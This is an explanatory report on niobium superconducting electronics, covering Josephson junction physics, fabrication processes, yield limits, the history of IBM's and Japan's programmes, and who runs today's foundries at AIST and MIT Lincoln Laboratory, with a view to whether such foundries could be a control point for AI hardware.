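# Superconducting Electronics Foundries: Who Runs Them and Whether They Could Be a Control Point for AI Hardware

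## How niobium circuits are made and what counts as a foundry

Superconducting electronics builds digital circuits from metals, usually niobium, that lose all electrical resistance at low temperature. The circuits use Josephson junctions instead of transistors as switches and run at about 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. The junctions switch very fast and use very little energy, which is why people consider the technology as possible hardware for artificial intelligence. Only a handful of fabrication lines can make complex circuits of this kind, and governments or defence sponsors run or pay for most of them. Whoever controls those lines might therefore be able to decide who gets superconducting AI hardware, if it ever becomes useful. Whether they could depends a good deal on how hard the circuits are to make and what makes them hard.

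### The switch and the bit

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, which in these circuits is about a nanometre of aluminium oxide. Current crosses the barrier with no voltage up to a limit called the critical current. Above that limit a voltage appears, and a properly damped junction gives off one pulse a few picoseconds long, then returns to zero voltage.

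Every such pulse has the same area: its voltage summed over its duration is always 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds. This is because magnetic flux through a superconducting loop comes only in whole multiples of the flux quantum, Φ₀, and exactly one quantum enters or leaves when a junction in the loop switches. Single flux quantum (SFQ) logic, reviewed at length in Tolpygo's *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016), uses these quanta to store and send bits. A loop with one flux quantum in it stores a 1, and an empty loop stores a 0. To move the bit, a junction switches and sends the quantum out as a pulse, which makes the next junction switch because that junction already carries about 70% of its critical current. *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* (2025), a review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, points out that two pulses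 this short will hardly ever reach a gate at the same moment. Most gates therefore take a clock signal, and a pulse between two clock ticks means 1, while no pulse means 0.

The fixed area also makes the energy easy to work out. Energy is current times voltage, summed over time. If the current stays roughly constant during the switch, the sum is just the current times Φ₀. Holmes (2019), in *Fabrication Challenges for Superconductor Electronics*, uses the critical current, and for a junction of 0.1 milliamperes this gives

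E = I × Φ₀ = (1 × 10⁻⁴ A) × (2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ V·s) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J.

Tolpygo instead uses the bias current, about 0.7 of the critical current, and a larger junction (0.175 mA), the average in published SFQ cells. This gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, close to the result from the other convention.

Neither number includes refrigeration. Removing one watt of heat at 4.2 K takes about 352 watts of wall power in the largest helium plants and 3,520 in small coolers, which raises the 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J to between 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ J. With refrigeration included, Tolpygo compared an 88-watt Intel desktop processor with a hypothetical SFQ chip that had one junction for each Intel transistor and ran at the same clock speed. The SFQ chip would use 250 to 2,500 watts. A more optimistic estimate in the same article, based on single-bit operations, made SFQ 25 to 250 times more energy-efficient than the transistor chip,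 but no known architecture could reach that figure because superconducting memory was neither compact nor efficient. These circuits could save energy, but that depends heavily on their design.

Niobium circuits run at about 4 K because niobium superconducts only below 9.2 K and because cooling reduces thermal noise. Liquid helium, at 4.2 K, leaves a comfortable margin below niobium's limit. Tolpygo estimates that a reliable switch needs roughly 10⁴ times the thermal energy of its surroundings. An SFQ switch's energy of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J comes near that in liquid helium, at about 4,000 times the thermal energy, but would be only about 60 times at room temperature.

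### From bare wafer to circuit

The most advanced publicly documented process is the one at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence-funded laboratory in Massachusetts, according to SCE Futures' online course notes (*Lecture 8*). Most of the details below come from two publications written at the laboratory: Tolpygo's review and *Advanced Fabrication Processes for Superconducting Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits* (Tolpygo, Bolkhovsky and colleagues, 2015).

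The junctions begin as a trilayer of niobium, aluminium oxide and niobium that covers the whole wafer. A sputtering machine fires argon ions at a block of niobium, and the atoms they knock loose settle on the silicon. The machine deposits about 150 nanometres of niobium, then 8 of aluminium. The operators let in a little pure oxygen, which turns the surface of the aluminium into oxide, and then add the upper niobium, all without breaking the vacuum. They use aluminium because it coats niobium evenly and oxidises predictably, whereas niobium's own oxide makes a poor barrier.

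The oxygen step sets the critical current density, the largest supercurrent a junction carries per unit of area. This density falls exponentially with the thickness of the oxide barrier. According to SCE Futures' figures, an extra tenth of a nanometre cuts it to slightly more than a third of its value. Lincoln aims for 100 microamperes per square micrometre, so the 0.1 mA junction in the calculation above would have an area of one square micrometre.

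The next step defines the junctions. A lithography machine called a stepper projects the pattern through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, the resist. Chlorine plasma then etches away the upper niobium wherever the resist has been removed, and stops at the oxide. This leaves small niobium pillars, each one a junction with the edge of its barrier exposed. Lincoln protects that edge with anodisation, an electrochemical treatment that grows about 50 nanometres of oxide on every bare surface. Another round of lithography and etching cuts the lower niobium into wires.

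The operators then cover everything with silicon dioxide and polish it back until the tops of the junctions show. Without this step, called planarization, each layer would have the bumps of the one below, which would put parts of the next exposure out of focus. On the flat surface, they deposit a thin film of molybdenum and etch it into resistors. Nearly every junction needs a resistor beside it to damp it, because an undamped junction of this type stays in its voltage state after it switches instead of resetting.

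Every wiring layer is made in the same cycle. The operators sputter niobium, pattern and etch it, and cover it with oxide about two and a half times as thick. They polish the oxide flat, measure the remaining thickness at 49 points on the wafer, and add more oxide if the polishing removed too much. Then they etch holes through the oxide down to the metal. The next niobium layer fills these holes, forming vias, the vertical connections between layers. The full process, with nine superconducting layers, takes more than 400 steps.

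Other fabrication lines order the layers differently. Lincoln puts its junctions near the top of the stack. The "Nb04" process at the Shanghai institute SIMIT starts with resistors and junctions at the bottom and builds the wiring over them, using 19 masks in all (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Development of 15kA/cm² Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits*).

Niobium circuits are made with tools built for ordinary silicon chipmaking, and no step needs an extreme ultraviolet machine. Lincoln's sputtering, etching and polishing tools are Applied Materials models, its oxide tool is from Novellus, and its Canon stepper uses ultraviolet light of 248 nanometres. Some lines use older "i-line" steppers at 365 nanometres, which limited Japan's national process to features of about 800 nanometres. SCE Futures compares Lincoln's 350-nanometre features with those of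 a leading transistor factory, which uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres to print features of 20 to 30 nanometres and stacks 10 to 15 or more layers of copper.

Setting up a line takes more than some second-hand equipment. Tolpygo reports that early proponents of SFQ blamed circuit failures on immature fabrication and expected to fix it with modest investment and used tools, but twenty-five years of work proved them wrong.

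### What limits the size of a circuit

By 2016 superconducting processes matched or exceeded, in linewidth and number of layers, the process Intel used in 1997 for the Pentium II, a chip with 7.5 million transistors, but no superconducting circuits of comparable complexity followed. *Characterization of Flux Trapping in and Fabrication of Large-Scale Superconductor Circuits* (Golden, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical demonstrated circuits have no more than a hundred thousand junctions. The exceptions are mainly D-Wave's quantum annealing processors and shift registers, which are long chains of identical one-bit cells used as test circuits. Junction density remains three to four orders of magnitude below the density of CMOS, the standard transistor technology, according to *Mitigation of Magnetic Flux Trapping in Superconducting Electronics Using Moats* (Kapur, Tolpygo and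 colleagues, 2026).

Part of the explanation is uniformity. Every junction has to come out close to its designed critical current, and the working margins of real circuits are often below ±10%. If p is the chance that one junction falls inside the margin, the chance that all N junctions in a circuit do is pᴺ. With a margin of ±10% and a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 2%, a million-junction chip works slightly more than half the time. With a standard deviation of 2.5%, the same odds hold only up to about ten thousand junctions. The average for a whole wafer can also miss the target. Of 80 wafers that Lincoln made between the start of 2014 and September 2015, Tolpygo and colleagues found 44 whose average junction was within 10% of target.

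Larger junctions vary less, and Tolpygo calculated that at the traditional average current of 0.175 mA, this variation would not limit circuit size even on a chip with several million junctions. But the energy per switch is proportional to the current, so designers want small junctions, and below about 0.05 mA the fabrication process does limit circuit size. Outlier junctions probably become a limit before ordinary variation does.

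Space is another constraint. A junction with its resistor and contacts occupies around 12 square micrometres, many times the area of the junction alone. It also needs an inductor, which is a carefully sized length of wire. Designers usually run inductors between two ground planes to stop neighbouring signals from leaking into each other, so one layer of inductors uses three layers of niobium. This is the main reason layer count matters so much. Tolpygo found that beyond two layers of inductors, the shunted junctions themselves fill the chip, at a realistic 2 to 4 million per square centimetre, and further layers only make routing easier. Finer lines also save space, but less than one would expect from transistors. Among the shift-register cells that Golden and colleagues show, one with 250-nanometre lines measured 12 by 8 micrometres. Another with the same linewidth, but with denser junctions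 that need no separate resistor, measured 9 by 6.

Power delivery also limits the most common SFQ family. These circuits feed all their junctions in parallel, so a million junctions would draw about 122 amperes, and the most anyone had delivered by 2016 was about 3 amperes. Tolpygo put the ceiling for such circuits at 20,000 to 30,000 junctions. The large shift registers avoid this limit by using alternating current.

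Niobium circuits can also fail because of trapped flux, a problem transistor chips don't have. If any magnetic field is present while a chip cools through its superconducting transition, some of the field can freeze into the niobium as tiny vortices, and a vortex in the wrong place stops a circuit from working. The fault can move or vanish the next time someone warms the chip and cools it again, so it is very hard to diagnose. Designers usually protect the circuit with moats, which are slots in the ground plane that collect the flux far enough from the junctions to do no harm.

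Experiments differ on how well moats work. Golden and colleagues tested chips with 108,500 junctions each, in shielded fields of up to about 1.2 microtesla. Slit moats 0.3 micrometres wide, covering less than 2% of the circuit, gave a fully working chip in every cooldown. Chips with ground planes less than 0.6 micrometres apart never worked, so adding layers can itself cause flux trapping problems. Simulations in *Extraction and Simulation of the Impact of Flux Trapping in Moats* (2024) also showed that with well-designed moats, variation in critical currents matters more than the flux does. Kapur and colleagues imaged single vortices in patterned niobium films and found that some stuck to defects in the metal before they could reach a moat, even in fields below 1 microtesla. They still call flux trapping a major obstacle to large-scale integration. The results are compatible, since a regular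 circuit like a shift register has more room for moats than a denser, more varied one.

Oxidation recipes, film quality and the spacing of planes all depend on process knowledge. A newcomer can buy the machines but has to gain that knowledge by running wafers.

### Why most silicon factories cannot take these wafers

Although the tools are ordinary, contamination makes it hard to use the ones in an existing chip factory. Certain metals spread through hot silicon and leave electrical traps that ruin transistors, so cleanrooms restrict which materials may enter each machine. SNF, Stanford University's shared fabrication laboratory, bars wafers with any metal on them from its cleanest tools, which are used for the steps before wiring. Its next group of tools accepts about a dozen named metals, but not niobium. Industry-style research lines follow the same principle. *3D-Integrated Superconducting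 qubits* (Mayer, Bender and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Fraunhofer institute EMFT in Munich splits its 200-millimetre pilot line into a strict CMOS part and a separate part for niobium and indium.

Superconducting circuits are also vulnerable to contamination. *Snowmass 2021* (2022), a survey of sensor fabrication for particle physics, notes that magnetic materials spoil superconductivity. Hydrogen is a subtler problem. Etching, polishing and even moist air can put it into niobium, according to *Diffusion stop-layers for superconducting integrated circuits and qubits with Nb-based Josephson junctions* (2010). At Lincoln, it shifted junctions by up to about 10%, enough to use up a circuit's whole margin.

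Niobium circuits also tolerate less heat. Holmes puts the limit for finished niobium junctions below 200 °C, compared with 400 °C for CMOS wiring. Lincoln therefore deposits its oxide at 150 °C, but Tolpygo and colleagues suspect that oxide deposited at such a low temperature holds the hydrogen that later leaks into the junctions. So a transistor factory would need different insulator recipes as well as separate tools, and it would get very little business in return. Abdel-Kareem, in the trade publication *Quantum Computing Report*, puts the cost of a mask set at $800,000 to more than $5 million, and quantum chips spread that cost over dozens or hundreds of wafers a year rather than the thousands typical of a commercial chip.

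Different materials may avoid much of this problem. Tantalum is on Stanford's list, and *Ta-based Josephson junctions using insulating ALD TaN tunnel barriers* (2025) reports tantalum junctions made on 300-millimetre wafers in a CMOS-compatible process, with yields above 95%. The junctions are meant for both SFQ circuits and qubits. *CMOS-Compatible Ultrathin Superconducting NbN Thin Films Deposited by Reactive Ion Sputtering* (2024) found that niobium nitride films also suit 300-millimetre factories. The related compound niobium titanium nitride withstands normal processing temperatures. The barrier to using ordinary factories is therefore specific to niobium, and it may not last.

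### Digital lines, qubit lines and kinds of foundry

Many more organisations make Josephson junctions than make digital circuits from them, because most superconducting quantum computers also use junctions. Qubit chips and digital chips have little else in common. Mayer and colleagues' qubit chip is 12.3 millimetres on a side and has 24 qubits, with one junction each, in two layers of aluminium. Golden and colleagues' digital chip is 5 millimetres on a side and has 108,500 junctions, made in a process with eight layers of niobium. A qubit has to hold its energy for as long as possible (up to 15 microseconds in Munich), so its makers keep lossy insulators and surfaces away from it. A digital junction, by contrast, has a resistor next to it to absorb energy.

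A digital line makes multilayer logic with thousands of junctions or more, while a qubit line makes low-loss quantum devices, usually with far fewer junctions and layers. Counting qubit lines as sources of digital circuits would make the field look far less concentrated than it is. The two kinds of line are not entirely separate, though. According to *Fabrication Process and Properties of Fully-Planarized Deep-Submicron Nb/Al-AlOx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2014), Lincoln's digital junctions grew out of a decade of work on niobium trilayers for qubits. D-Wave has features of both. Its annealers are quantum devices that run at thousandths of a kelvin, but one 2015 model had 128,000 junctions, and the process used to make them has six niobium layers.

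Fabrication lines differ in who can use them as well as in what they can make. A research foundry makes outside designs for research, usually in small numbers and under a public sponsor. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *SQUILL Foundry*, a qubit line, works this way and has delivered more than 400 devices to researchers. A merchant foundry makes chips to other companies' designs for payment. SEEQC's *Foundry Services* offers niobium processes with four to eight layers, and the typical wait is six weeks for four layers and eight weeks for six. SkyWater's *Lab to line, without leaving our fab* advertises a six-layer niobium process with a junction layer. A private line serves only the company that owns it. IBM's *300mm fab* describes qubit chips made on such a line.

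Real production lines mix these types. In 2016, D-Wave's proprietary, unpublished process ran in a commercial foundry in Bloomington, Minnesota, then owned by Cypress Semiconductor. Because the process belonged to D-Wave, another customer could not simply have ordered it from the plant. Accepting outside orders also does not guarantee quality. In 2019 Holmes, then a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, wrote that no commercial foundry could make circuits as complex as the government's superconducting computer programme required.

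A control point is a stage of production that everyone must go through and where a government or firm can refuse supply, attach conditions to it or monitor it. Few production lines, recipes that are hard to develop and restricted access are signs of a control point, but they are not sufficient. A stage is not a control point if a determined buyer can go to another line, build one or switch to a material that ordinary factories accept.

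## From IBM's cancelled project to Japan's public fabrication line

Large companies once made superconducting circuits on their own fabrication lines, mostly with their own money. IBM had the biggest programme and ended it in 1983. Several Japanese companies continued for some years, and a public institute now runs the process that one of them, NEC, began. The companies' reasons for leaving matter to the question of control, since production can become concentrated in a few organisations simply because no others want to do it.

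### IBM's Josephson computer

IBM had already failed once with superconducting computers. Its first project, dropped in early 1965, used the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field of one superconducting wire shuts off the superconductivity of another. According to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012), the project failed because the thin-film fabrication methods of the time never produced enough working circuits.

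The Josephson work began in 1964 with one researcher, Juri Matisoo, who took over unused equipment from the cryotron project. By 1966 he had a junction that switched in less than a nanosecond, and IBM built a programme around it. The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted a fast machine to break Soviet codes, and in late 1972 it agreed to pay about a quarter of the costs (Mody 2016, *Between research and development*). AT&T and Sperry ran projects about a tenth as large, in case IBM succeeded. At its peak in the early 1980s, IBM's programme had around 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. Mody estimates the total cost at roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars.

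IBM's circuits used latching logic rather than SFQ pulses. In latching logic, a junction that switches into its voltage state stays there until the end of the clock cycle. The power supply then reverses polarity, and the junction should drop back to zero voltage as the current passes through zero. Sometimes it instead goes straight into the voltage state of the opposite polarity. This error, called punchthrough, becomes more likely the faster the supply reverses. Researchers at Bell Labs at first expected a safe speed below which it would never happen. Later theory and a 1982 IBM experiment showed that the probability falls exponentially as the reversal slows but never reaches zero. Gallagher and colleagues estimate that a large machine with 2.5-micrometre features might have managed a 2-nanosecond cycle but probably not a 1-nanosecond one.

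In 1980 IBM asked Emerson Pugh, a physicist with experience in product development, to compare Josephson logic with the bipolar silicon transistors in its mainframes over the following 15 years. His committee estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast for the same power. Supporters and silicon specialists disagreed about whether that was enough to justify continuing. A task force met at the end of the year, and 12 of its 15 members voted to cancel the project. One of the other three, the engineer Joseph Logue, argued that bad management made it hard to tell whether the technology itself was at fault. IBM put him in charge, and he asked for two years to find out. Most of the project veterans Mody interviewed reject Logue's criticism, though they concede that basic choices, such as whether to make the junctions from lead or niobium, had stayed open for a long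 time.

The programme did show that most of a computer could work. Its engineers built the slowest signal path of a proposed machine across three chips and ran it with a cycle time of 3.7 nanoseconds, or about 270 MHz, close to their target of 300 MHz. The cache, the small, fast memory that a processor uses constantly, was late, so they substituted a wire with a 1-nanosecond delay.

Fabrication also went fairly well. IBM began setting up a development line at East Fishkill, New York, in 1981 and finished it in 1982. By mid-1983 the line met most of its tolerance targets. Critical currents on a chip varied by ±10 to 15% in arrays of 1,000 to 2,000 small switching circuits, which would be too much for many SFQ circuits but was close to what IBM's designs needed. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that fabrication was an enormous challenge but not what limited the project. All three worked at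 IBM and may be generous to it, but the line's results disproved critics' claim that nobody could control such a thin barrier well enough to make computer chips.

IBM set up and qualified that line in at most two and a half years. This gives a rough idea of how fast a rich company could replace a line it had lost access to, although IBM started with a large staff who already knew the technology, and its circuits were much coarser than today's.

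IBM wanted a 4,096-bit cache memory with an access time of about a nanosecond, but its laboratories in Yorktown Heights and Zurich could not find a robust design, and the memory never worked. Thermal noise also kept critical currents from going much below 100 microamperes. Engineers could shrink the junctions but not reduce their current in proportion, so denser chips would have used more power. When Pugh repeated his comparison, even the optimistic estimates had become less favourable. Gallagher and colleagues put the expected advantage over silicon by then at about a factor of three at introduction, and probably less later.

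IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983. The veterans now agree that this was right but disagree about why. Some point to the memory, some to punchthrough and some to the unexpectedly long run of progress in silicon. Sperry stopped at the same time. In 1984 a National Research Council study for the US Navy urged the federal government to fill the gap, but the government did not. The main commercial successor was HYPRES, a small company founded by former IBM staff.

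### From lead to niobium

The chips in IBM's three-chip test had junctions of lead alloy. Lead was easy to work with but soft, so the strain of cooling a chip to 4 kelvin and warming it again could damage the films each time. Large machines would have had too many junctions to accept that risk. The junctions also aged in storage. *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) explains that metals such as indium, gold and bismuth diffuse into the lead even at room temperature and change how the junction behaves. Processing had to stay below 100 °C.

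Niobium is hard and stable, but its natural oxide has a high dielectric constant, so early niobium junctions that used the oxide as a barrier stored a lot of charge and switched more slowly. IBM got around this by placing each junction on the edge of a niobium film, where its area was very small, with lead alloy still on the other side of the barrier. The East Fishkill line made these hybrid junctions.

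Other companies found the lasting solution. Researchers at Sperry covered a whole wafer with one junction, then removed most of it to leave many small ones. A group at Bell Labs deposited a thin layer of aluminium on the niobium and oxidised the aluminium instead of the niobium. Combining these methods produced the niobium trilayer that digital fabrication lines still use. Hasuo (1992), in *Toward the Realization of a Josephson Computer*, dates the new junction to 1983, the year IBM cancelled its project. Takada (1989) reported that niobium and niobium nitride junctions survived both repeated cooling and long storage.

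Better junctions would probably not have saved IBM's project, since its worst problems were memory and competition from silicon. The company returned to niobium on a smaller scale. In the late 1980s, its researchers took trilayers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and worked out how to polish the insulation flat over the finished junctions without breaking the barriers. They did this on IBM's silicon research line at Yorktown Heights, with DARPA funding. A silicon line could therefore process niobium when its owner wanted it to, although this was a research line, not a factory.

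### Japan's supercomputer project

IBM's progress with lead alloys drew several Japanese laboratories into the field around 1980. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) then included Josephson devices in a national project to build a supercomputer. *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project* (Fransman, 2009) gives two of the motives. Companies were underinvesting in new kinds of chip because nobody knew which would pay off, and the government was worried about competition from IBM.

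The machine was to perform 10 billion calculations a second, about 20 times as many as the supercomputers of the time. *Overview of scientific computing system* gives the total budget as 23 billion yen, then about $100 million, but only part of this went to superconductors. According to *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops* (1984), the chip research also included gallium arsenide circuits and high-electron-mobility transistors, and two other programmes covered architecture and software. The total is therefore not comparable with IBM's spending on Josephson computing. Sources date the project's start to either 1981 or January 1982, probably because Japan's 1981 fiscal year ran until March 1982.

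Hayakawa, who led the work at MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, wrote in 1986 that Japanese groups had carried on after IBM's decision because they still thought Josephson devices performed better than semiconductors. They had some evidence for this, including a Nippon Telegraph and Telephone gate that switched in 4.2 picoseconds. Hayakawa's laboratory had made a multiplier with 650 gates and a string of 1,024 niobium nitride junctions whose critical currents had a standard deviation of only 1.6%.

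Complete circuits followed. NEC demonstrated a 1-kilobit memory in 1987, and in 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit memory and a 4-bit microprocessor with a 1.1 GHz clock. That clock was slightly faster than IBM's engineers had considered practical for latching logic, though a small processor can tolerate more punchthrough than a mainframe can. But by then IBM had made a 5-kilobit silicon cache that worked at room temperature with an access time under a nanosecond. Mody writes that Japan's effort ended in 1989 with the same conclusion as IBM's, that silicon had improved too fast.

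In the 1980s, at least half a dozen organisations in two countries could make moderately complex Josephson circuits. Most stopped because they saw no market, not because a government or competitor blocked them.

### How NEC's process became a public one

The International Superconductivity Technology Center (ISTEC) kept the Japanese niobium process going, though it was founded for a different purpose. It opened in January 1988, amid excitement over newly discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. According to The Scientist's *U.S. Absent From Japan's New Center*, about 50 Japanese companies funded it, among them Toshiba, Hitachi, power utilities and banks, and MITI coordinated the effort. Much of its later work was on superconducting wire for power equipment. A small division worked on niobium circuits, for years at NEC's research campus in Tsukuba.

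Two engineers, Mutsuo Hidaka and Shuichi Nagasawa, provide most of the continuity. Hidaka joined NEC in 1982 and Nagasawa in 1983. Both were seconded to ISTEC's laboratory, Nagasawa in 1998 and Hidaka in 2002, and since 2013 both have worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. The oldest process that AIST used in 2021 goes back to a 4-kilobit memory that Nagasawa and others described in 1995, while he was at NEC.

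Between 2002 and 2007 NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial technology, paid for a project to make this process reliable for designers. Hidaka, Nagasawa and colleagues (2008) report that they overhauled every step, began routinely checking every wafer, and raised the share of usable wafers from 50% to more than 90%. They also developed a second process with nine niobium layers. In *Recent Progress in Superconductive Digital Electronics*, Ortlepp and Uhlmann (2008), based at a German university, called the line the most advanced of its kind in the world. They counted only two other active foundries for superconducting digital circuits, HYPRES in New York and FLUXONICS in Jena, Germany.

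The line still produced only about ten wafers a month. Its users were ISTEC's own designers, Nagoya University, Yokohama National University and a national communications institute, and together they built a library of more than 200 standard circuit cells. The largest design was a microprocessor with 22,302 junctions. Its parts all worked at high speed when the designers tested them separately, but each needed slightly different operating conditions, and by 2008 nobody had been able to run the whole processor. About one junction in 10,000 was defective, and Ortlepp and Uhlmann suspected that this was a general limit of niobium junctions with aluminium oxide barriers.

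By October 2009 the niobium division had moved from NEC's campus to AIST's (Hasuo, *Recent Activities at ISTEC*, 2009). AIST set up its own clean room for superconducting circuits, CRAVITY, in 2012, and Hidaka and Nagasawa joined AIST in 2013.

### CRAVITY's processes and what they achieved

CRAVITY worked on 3-inch wafers, about 76 millimetres across. *Fabrication Process for Superconducting Digital Circuits* (Hidaka and Nagasawa, 2021) describes three routine processes: the old four-layer standard (STP2), a faster four-layer version (HSTP) and the nine-layer process (ADP2). AIST has since added two four-layer processes with planarized insulation, PHSTP and 1KP. A critical current density of 10 kiloamperes per square centimetre equals Lincoln's 100 microamperes per square micrometre.

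| Process | Niobium layers | Critical current density (kA/cm²) | Smallest junction (µm) | Narrowest line (µm) | Planarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 × 2 | 1.5 | No |
| HSTP | 4 | 10 | 1 × 1 | 1.0 | No |
| ADP2 | 9 | 10 | 1 × 1 | 1.0 | Lower seven layers |
| PHSTP | 4 | 10 | 1 × 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 1KP | 4 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1.0 | Yes |

In the nine-layer process, the power lines are at the bottom, the long-distance signal wiring is in the middle and the junctions are near the top. Planarization also lets engineers make the films thinner. *Planarized Nb 4-Layer Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Circuits* (Nagasawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021) found that thinner films strengthen the magnetic coupling between neighbouring wires. Some low-power logic families depend on that coupling, and simulations showed that their gates could then be further apart.

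Critical current density is the hardest quantity to control. CRAVITY's operators oxidised the aluminium in a mixture of 99% argon and 1% oxygen, with the wafer stage at 20 °C, and adjusted the pressure according to the latest measurements. This kept the critical current density of the nine-layer process within ±10% of its target over 18 months. Within a single chip, the critical currents of junctions larger than one square micrometre had a standard deviation below 2%. Hidaka and Nagasawa assume that a circuit should tolerate errors of ±20%, so a wafer that is 10% off target still leaves some room for differences between junctions. Other quantities were less steady, and faulty equipment put the resistance of the molybdenum layer off by as much as 25% for part of the same period.

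The line supplied several thousand digital chips a year to collaborators in Japan and abroad. Researchers at Kyushu and Nagoya universities used it to make a 4-bit processor with 25,477 junctions, which ran at up to 32 GHz. An 8-bit processor with 33,467 junctions reached 57.2 GHz in 2022.

### What one defect in 100,000 junctions means

To measure defects, the engineers put large shift registers on every wafer. Six test chips with a total of 413,940 junctions had four defects, or about one per 100,000 junctions. That is a tenth of the rate that Ortlepp and Uhlmann had thought might apply generally. Much of the improvement came from a new way of depositing the silicon dioxide, which left fewer small particles under the junctions. These particles can raise a junction's critical current enough to make the circuit fail.

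The defect rate gives an estimate of how many chips will work. If each junction has a small chance d of being defective, a chip with N junctions has Nd defects on average. The Poisson formula then gives the probability that it has none:

P = e^(−Nd)

With a defect rate of d = 1/100,000 per junction, a chip with 100,000 junctions has one defect on average and works with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. A chip with a million junctions has ten defects on average and works with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. CRAVITY would have needed several years of its entire output to produce one working chip of that size. For 37% of million-junction chips to work, the defect rate would have to fall to one in a million.

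The formula assumes that defects occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, that any one of them ruins the chip, and that nothing else does. Real wafers don't fit any of these assumptions. CRAVITY's defects were mostly near the edge of the wafer, and such clustering leaves more chips free of defects than the formula predicts. A designer could also add spare circuits to replace faulty ones. But chips also fail for reasons besides defects, such as trapped flux or narrow operating margins. In 2009, when the defect rate was still around one in 10,000, the formula would have given a yield of 37% for a chip with 10,000 junctions, but Hasuo reported yields of up to 10%.

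Four defects are also very few to base a rate on. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of four is about 1.1 to 10.2, which implies a yield between 8% and 77% for a 100,000-junction chip. *Nb 9-Layer Fabrication Process for Superconducting Large-Scale SFQ Circuits* (Nagasawa, Hinode and colleagues, 2014) reports a 100% yield for shift registers that included 70,000 junctions. This is closer to the formula's prediction than it sounds, because at one defect per 100,000 junctions about half of all chips that size should be perfect anyway.

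The million-junction result is more robust, because even at the favourable end of the interval only about 7% of such chips would work. Ordinary variation between junctions would by itself spoil just under half of them at a ±10% margin, so stray defects are the more serious obstacle to large chips on this line.

### Qufab and its terms of access

AIST rebuilt CRAVITY as Qufab, the Superconducting Quantum Circuit Fabrication Facility, in 2022. *Superconducting digital circuits fabrication process at AIST* (China, Nagasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the change from 3-inch to 4-inch wafers and the replacement of 27 machines, with more to follow by March 2025. The list of processes had grown to include one with ten niobium layers. AIST's *Superconducting Quantum Circuit Prototyping Facility* gives the clean room's area as 720 square metres and lists more than 50 main pieces of equipment.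 Its electron-beam machine can draw features as small as 20 nanometres, but the standard digital processes have a minimum line width of one micrometre.

The new name reflects a new purpose. AIST's *Superconducting Quantum Circuit Fabrication Facility* describes a shared facility for prototypes of quantum computers, quantum annealers and the circuits that control qubits. Qufab is therefore both a digital line and a qubit line. Its 1KP process seems to suit quantum work because its low critical current density reduces the energy per switch and its resistors are palladium, which AIST uses for circuits that run at thousandths of a kelvin.

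Qufab began a regular foundry service in October 2024. Users send in designs, AIST combines several of them on one wafer, and each user gets back only their own chips. In the arrangement China and colleagues describe, the pattern holds 16 chip designs, two of which AIST needs for its own tests. A 4-inch wafer yields about 14 copies of each design, so one wafer gives users roughly 200 chips of 5 by 5 millimetres, which is plenty for experiments but very few for building computers in quantity.

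For the fiscal year that began in April 2026, AIST offers six runs each of PHSTP and 1KP. Applications for the fourth run closed on 30 September, and designs were due on 29 October. Public institutions and private companies from Japan or abroad may apply, but only for research. AIST gives prices on request. The offer excludes the nine-layer process used to make the two large processors.

The terms were broader at first. In December 2024, China and colleagues described the service as open to research and commercial use, and a 2025 AIST information sheet still mentioned prototypes of circuits for commercial applications. AIST has not explained the narrower wording of 2026. A foreign company can probably still test a design at Qufab, but it would need another supplier for chips it meant to sell.

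Most of the funding for this work is public, and most of it is for quantum computing. *Current Status of Superconducting Electronics (SCE) in Japan* (Yoshikawa, 2025) lists AIST as a participant in two large national programmes. The Cabinet Office and the Japan Science and Technology Agency sponsor one, which aims to produce an error-corrected quantum computer by 2050. The other, a NEDO programme on quantum and related computers, runs from 2018 to 2027. Digital logic gets smaller grants from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, which also supported some of Hidaka and Nagasawa's work at CRAVITY.

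Universities are still the main known users of the digital processes. Yoshikawa's group at Yokohama National University has designed low-power logic for HSTP. From 2018 to 2024, Nagoya University led a project with AIST aimed at a microprocessor in the 100 GHz class. Koji Inoue of Kyushu University leads a grant-funded project on superconducting computer architecture, which runs until 2027 and includes work on hardware for neural networks.

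## MIT Lincoln Laboratory's defence-funded research foundry

The US government did not follow the 1984 advice to fill the gap IBM had left, but it began a similar effort in August 2014. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the US intelligence services, started a programme called Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3) to build a prototype superconducting computer. The programme relied on MIT Lincoln Laboratory to make the chips.

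Lincoln is a federally funded research and development centre that MIT runs under an Air Force contract. Other agencies pay for work through the same contract. Papers from the superconducting group have credited IARPA, DARPA and the Pentagon's research office at different times, each alongside an Air Force contract number.

### Why IARPA used Lincoln

IARPA wanted to know whether anyone could build a superconducting computer that solved important problems, and whether its advantage over ordinary machines would justify building it. The main attraction was lower electricity use. Holmes compares Titan, a supercomputer that drew 8.2 megawatts excluding cooling, with a projected superconducting machine of about the same speed that would draw 80 kilowatts including cooling. That projection dates from 2013, before the programme had made any hardware, and Tolpygo's later estimates were much less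 favourable.

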